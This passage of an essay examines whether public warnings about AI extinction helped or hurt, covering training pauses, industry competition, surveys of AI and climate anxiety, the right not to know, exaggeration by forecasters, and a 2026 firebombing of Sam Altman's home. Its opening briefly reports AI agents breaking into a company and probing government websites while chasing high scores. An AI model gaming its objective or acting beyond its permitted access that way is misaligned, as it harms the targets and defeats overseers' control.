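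The August pauses can't have been a response to the September warnings. The pause of 25 September followed two weeks of intense public argument, which may have made OpenAI more ready to act, but it also followed an incident. The Associated Press linked that pause to cases in which agents had probed American government websites. Each interruption in the table followed something an AI system had done, rather than a warning alone. Amodei's essay mostly led to promises about evaluators.

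Earlier warnings may still have affected how people understood the incidents. Safety researchers had predicted for years that AI agents would pursue high scores in ways their makers never intended. Without that idea, OpenAI might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure, closed the hole and carried on training. METR, which investigated it, exists largely because people feared such behaviour. Similarly, the theory of ozone loss had given scientists a good idea of what to look for by the time they found a hole over Antarctica.

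The incidents also made the warnings more persuasive. Coxon's post came out two months after the break-in, when readers had a recent example of AI agents attacking a real company. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in the same month as the break-in, so the reactions to the post and the letter don't show the effect of warnings alone. The May 2023 statement on extinction is a better test because no comparable incident preceded it. No leading company responded by announcing a pause in training.

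### Whether others would have built it anyway

Patel asked Legg whether companies founded for the sake of safety had mainly sped AI up. Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he thought much of it would have happened before too long anyway. He said that researchers who are about to publish often discover that somebody else has had a similar idea. He also pointed out that DeepMind wasn't responsible for ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped to draw investment into the field. Legg has an obvious interest in this answer, though he admitted that it was very hard to judge what would have happened otherwise.

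The events of 2012 support him. After Hinton and his students showed how well their software could recognise objects, they turned down Baidu's first offer and put themselves up for auction. DeepMind soon dropped out and Microsoft left twice. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while Google and Baidu were still raising their offers, because he wanted to work for Google. These companies saw the value of AI without needing stories about extinction. Five years later, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models.

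OpenAI also expected competition. In an email to its board on 1 October 2022, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman said he wanted to release a small language model "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a start-up, had just released a popular image generator. Altman added that such releases help discourage others from putting out similar models and make it harder for new rivals to raise money.

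On the other hand, somebody had to make the expensive bet that bigger language models would keep improving, and OpenAI made it early. DeepMind, according to *Book review*, underestimated the effect of scale in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Google had developed a capable chatbot by 2021 but had not released it to the public when ChatGPT appeared, and then rushed to release one. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have waited another year or two. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than a delay of twenty years or no delay.

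Without the warnings, different people would also have been in charge of AI development. Somebody would still have built powerful AI for money, perhaps a little later, but they might have had no safety team and no words to describe what could go wrong. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* asks whether it would really have been better if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about the risk.

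### Months lost against research gained

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that with warnings, an average of 400 people work on AI safety during the 15 years before the most dangerous systems arrive, for a total of 6,000 person-years. Without warnings, suppose an average of 100 people would have worked on it over the same period, for a total of 1,500 person-years, but the systems would have arrived m months later. During those extra months, the danger would have been obvious enough for 1,000 people to be working on it.

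The warnings then add 4,500 years of early research and remove 1,000 years of late research for every 12 months by which they brought the dangerous systems forward. If they brought those systems forward by 24 months, the loss would be 2,000 years, leaving a net gain of 2,500. The gain and loss would be equal at 54 months.

But late research may be worth more, because researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones instead of imagining them. If a year of late work is worth three years of early work, the break-even point falls to 18 months, and a speed-up of 24 months makes the warnings a mistake. A speed-up of a year or two could therefore be above or below the break-even point. The calculation also assumes that companies use what safety researchers discover, and it leaves out the laws that warnings led to and the safety research that made AI more useful.

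In 2010 or 2015, warnings could speed up AI development because few people took AGI seriously and a handful of worried founders and investors made a difference. Several commenters on the same forum post argue that the profit motive is now so strong that talk of doom can add little to it. A warning published today is unlikely to inspire another OpenAI, but it could still persuade a government that it must build AGI first.

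## The ethics of telling people about distressing risks

Comparing months lost with research gained leaves out the people whom warnings frighten. Most of them will never build or regulate an AI system, and some will lose sleep over something they read. Whether it is right to frighten them depends partly on how much they suffer. The best data on such distress come from climate change, which has worried young people for much longer than AI has.

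### How much distress there is

Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 75% thought the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives, ranging from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India and the Philippines.

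Someone can tell a survey that they are extremely worried and still sleep well, so reported worry doesn't establish impairment. The question about daily life comes closer to measuring impairment, but it relied on people's own judgement, and the survey included no standard test of mental health. Hickman and colleagues accept that they can't say whether climate anxiety is making anyone ill. The correlation between worry and disruption to daily life was only 0.22, so worry accounts for about 5% of the variation in disruption.

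Hickman and colleagues argue that governments add to the distress by failing to act. Young people who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the future than equally worried people who did not. But people who felt reassured by governments also reported more disruption to their lives (a correlation of 0.21), which does not fit the argument well. Some respondents may agree with any statement in a survey. Differences between countries could also explain the correlation, as Indians were among the most likely both to trust governments and to report disruption.

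Even a perfect measure of climate anxiety wouldn't show how much of it comes from warnings. Young Filipinos, for example, have lived through typhoons, so they would have had reason to be afraid even if no scientist had warned them.

Surveys about AI mostly measure opinions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI's effects on politics and the economy entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time. But Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* says this was also the first year the survey asked specifically about AI, so the result can't show that fear has grown.

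A few surveys come closer to measuring harm. Thriveworks (2026), a therapy provider, found that 21% of 2,000 American adults named AI as a top source of anxiety, and 48% named money. In another survey, 24% of 1,000 employees of larger American companies said AI was already harming their mental health (People Matters' *Employee distress driven by AI involvement in workplace*). The company behind that survey also sells mental health care, so both firms had a commercial interest in finding distress.

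*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* surveyed 3,270 people using standard questionnaires. People who were more anxious about AI also had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and general anxiety (0.34). Fear of AI may have caused some of these symptoms, but people who are already anxious may also be more likely to worry about AI.

Very little of this research concerns extinction. The main kinds of AI anxiety in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* are about learning to use AI, losing one's job, the misuse of AI and machines that seem too human. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025, published by Anthropic, 64% feared job losses and 27% feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation. The latter was the least common fear on the list, according to The Decoder's *Over half of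 Americans fear losing both their jobs*. The share who fear a rogue AI may have risen since the warnings of September 2026. None of these studies shows how many people extinction warnings have made unwell.

### The case for telling

People have a claim to know about a danger to their own lives and to have a say in whether anyone takes the risk, just as patients must consent before a surgeon operates. An AI company can't ask eight billion people individually. The nearest substitute is a public decision through elections and laws, and voters can't take part in that decision if they have never heard of the danger. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* extends the argument to children, citing the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child and calling it neither possible nor right to shield them from the subject.

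People are entitled to know about a risk they face, whether or not the warning does any good. Someone whose neighbour keeps explosives in the cellar should be told about them, even if the news is distressing.

Concealment can also destroy trust. From the late 1980s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, a fatal brain disease, in cattle. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Six years later the government announced that people had probably caught the disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The public still felt betrayed, and lost confidence in what the government said about other risks.

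### The right not to know

In medicine, people can sometimes refuse information about themselves. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys parts of the brain, usually starting in middle age, and has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show whether they have inherited it, but most people at risk choose not to be tested. A 1997 Council of Europe convention requires doctors to respect a patient's wish not to know.

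In 2004 the legal scholar Roberto Andorno based the right not to know on autonomy. According to *The Right to Know*, he argued that telling people something they don't want to hear takes a decision about their own information away from them and gives it to someone else. He thought people had to make clear that they didn't want to know, and that their wish could be overridden if respecting it would expose others to serious harm.

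Critics find it incoherent to defend ignorance in the name of autonomy, because people need information to run their own lives. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, replies that someone who declines a genetic test can still direct their own life. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, trace part of the dispute to two ideas of autonomy. The first is that autonomous people do what they want, and the second is that they have a duty to govern themselves. They argue that the first idea does not support an unlimited right to ignorance and that the second still allows some right to it.

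The case for telling people about a risk is weaker when the information is uncertain and nobody can act on it. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* makes this point about ambiguous genetic test results, which may cause distress without helping anyone choose a treatment. A forecast of extinction can be similarly distressing and unhelpful to someone with no influence over AI.

Some listeners are also more vulnerable than others. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected records of 4,527 people around the world who had taken the test for Huntington's disease. Afterwards, 44 of them, or about 1%, killed themselves, attempted suicide or went into a psychiatric hospital. The five who killed themselves all had symptoms of the disease already. People with a recent history of psychiatric illness were at greater risk. Those tested had chosen to find out, and clinics normally provide counselling,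 while people who come across a headline have had neither. But a positive test result is much more certain and personal than a headline about AI.

### When the danger is shared

A doctor can tell one patient about a risk and not tell another who would rather not know, but a newspaper can't choose which of its readers to inform. If people who didn't want to know had a right to everyone else's silence, those who did want to know would lose their right to be told. The right not to know about a shared danger can therefore be at most a right to look away. A campaigner respects that right by publishing a report that people can ignore, but violates it by projecting pictures of the dead onto a school.

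Andorno's exception for harm to others also matters more here, because voters who refuse to hear about a shared danger leave everyone less protected, whereas a patient who refuses a test mainly affects themselves and their family. Yet a single voter's ignorance makes almost no difference. It would therefore be harsh to blame someone who has read enough about extinction and wants to stop, but a minister or the director of an AI company does not have that excuse.

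If publicity can change how likely a catastrophe is, this most affects the objection that distress is pointless, because a warning can be useful if enough people respond to it together. Suppose a warning gives ten million people one day of misery each, or about 27,000 years in total, and that extinction would cost eight billion people an average of 40 years of life. If a day of misery is as bad as a lost day of life, the warning is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 12 million. That is a very small reduction, but nobody can tell whether a given article achieves it. If the article makes extinction more likely, the added risk does more harm than the misery.

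The calculation also leaves out who suffers the distress. Children can suffer it as much as adults but can't vote, which is a good reason to answer their questions truthfully and direct the campaign at adults.

If a comet too large to deflect were going to hit the Earth in a month, no vote could change the outcome, so the democratic argument for telling people would no longer apply. Some people would still want to know, so they could spend the month with their families. Others would much rather not know, and it would be almost impossible to respect both wishes in a disaster on that scale.

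### Whether a forecaster may exaggerate

If such a tiny reduction in risk can justify frightening ten million people, it might also seem to justify lying to them. In an earlier invented example, announcing an accurate forecast left the risk of a disaster at 20%, while announcing a 50% risk cut it to 5%. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has an obvious reason to announce 50%. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that it might be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

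People who believe the false number may also act on it in other ways. A public that thinks the risk is 50% may accept emergency powers, or a war against a country that refuses to stop, which it would have rejected at 20%. The forecaster also has to know how people will react. Suppose there is an even chance that alarm will set off an arms race instead. In that case, announcing 50% makes the risk 35%, and announcing 20% makes it 17%. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is 20% after the exaggerated forecast and 18.5% after the lower one. With these numbers, exaggeration does slightly more harm than good even before anyone discovers it.

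If the exaggeration is exposed, it can also do harm by leading the public to ignore later warnings. If it removed an extra 15 percentage points of risk, and each later warning would have removed 5 points from some other danger, it does net harm once the public ignores more than three of them. This argument is weakest for extinction, because someone convinced that AI is the last danger that will ever matter may think there are no later warnings to protect. But the lie could still damage the AI campaign itself, which lasts for years, because opponents would use it against every honest statement, including those made by other people.

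The argument from honesty against exaggerating a risk holds even if nobody finds out. People have a claim to help decide what to do about a danger, and therefore to know about it. A forecaster who inflates the number makes that decision for them and lets them think they made it themselves. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok suggested asking whether a liar could defend the practice in public. A forecaster who exaggerates couldn't, because an audience that knew how much each risk was inflated would correct for it. The same objection applies to an expert who believes the risk is 20% and says 5% to keep people calm.

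Most exaggeration is less blatant than a false number. For example, "This could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is 0.1% or 50%. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists who want public support have to offer scary scenarios and make little mention of their doubts, and that each must balance being effective against being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both," which his critics often left out. A forecaster can check a frightening statement by asking whether listeners would feel misled if they learned the forecaster's real estimate.

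### When a listener turns violent

The authorities say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* adds that it called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

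Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and accused prosecutors of oversimplifying the case (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). Neither account had been tested at trial by then. In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel, and they thought she might be an accomplice (Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026)).

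Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's property. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a weapon. Thubron reports no motive, so there is no basis for blaming warnings about AI.

The document in the first case, if genuine, is strong evidence that its author feared extinction. Psychosis would not rule this out, because a delusion has to be about something and the warnings may have supplied the subject. Without them, the same young man might have become obsessed with something else or never become violent. Zawahiri's message about biological weapons leaves the same uncertainty about what would have happened without the warnings.

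PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had not been one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he wrote in December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI argued that if people with legitimate concerns have no peaceful outlet, more of them will act alone. That may be true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it, since he had access to a peaceful group for about two years.

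In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An essay arguing that AI companies endanger everyone is well within both limits.

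A speaker can still share some moral blame for violence that they could have foreseen and easily made less likely. Since April 2026, nobody who warns about AI can claim that an attack is unthinkable. But silence would be a very harmful precaution, because millions of people would lose the warning on account of one listener. Altman himself did not ask for silence, and wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

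Other precautions take little effort. Speakers can criticise what companies do without calling individual executives murderers, avoid publishing home addresses, and report threats. They can also explain why violence would fail. Killing an executive would leave the company, its models and its rivals in place, and would discredit the campaign for regulation.

That explanation matters because condemnation alone can sound insincere from someone who says that a handful of executives may be about to kill everyone. Speakers also need to be precise about the use of force by governments. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing an international ban on dangerous AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This is very different from calling for a private attack, but a disturbed reader might miss the distinction, so a writer who makes such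 a proposal should state it more than once.

### How to warn people with care

A content warning, or trigger warning, is a notice that what follows may upset people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the available experiments, from 12 reports. The warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not make the material less upsetting. They did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

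Supporters of trigger warnings can reply that the purpose is to give people a choice, even if most read on. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) describes this as one of the main arguments for them. It is a fair argument for warnings about graphic descriptions of suffering, but it helps less with extinction, because anyone who reads "this article discusses whether AI will kill everyone" has already learned much of the bad news. Researchers also know little about how such warnings affect people with depression or eating disorders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

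Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty makes people stop listening, as forecasters often fear. Among the 5,780 participants, giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The figures were about matters such as unemployment, for which good data exist, so people may respond differently to a range for the risk of extinction. Still, a range is more honest than a single alarming number, and these experiments suggest that forecasters who give one lose little credibility.

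Warnings that include actions people can take tend to be more persuasive, and acting may also make the fear easier to bear. *Children's Coping in Disasters* cites qualitative research in which children coped with climate anxiety by taking action or seeking information, though some coped by avoiding the subject. Interviews like these can't show that action reduced the anxiety, since less anxious children may find it easier to act. Campaigners who suggest writing to a legislator have to be honest about how little one letter can do.

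People differ in how much they want to know. *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited* contrasts those who want every detail of their genetic risks with those who would rather deal with problems as they come. A clinic for Huntington's disease can serve both, because people can change their minds at any point before they hear the result. Writers can give readers a similar choice by putting the probability, the main reasons and the proposed remedy first, and leaving detailed descriptions of how people might die to a separate page. Headlines are harder to get right because readers see them before they can decide whether to read on.
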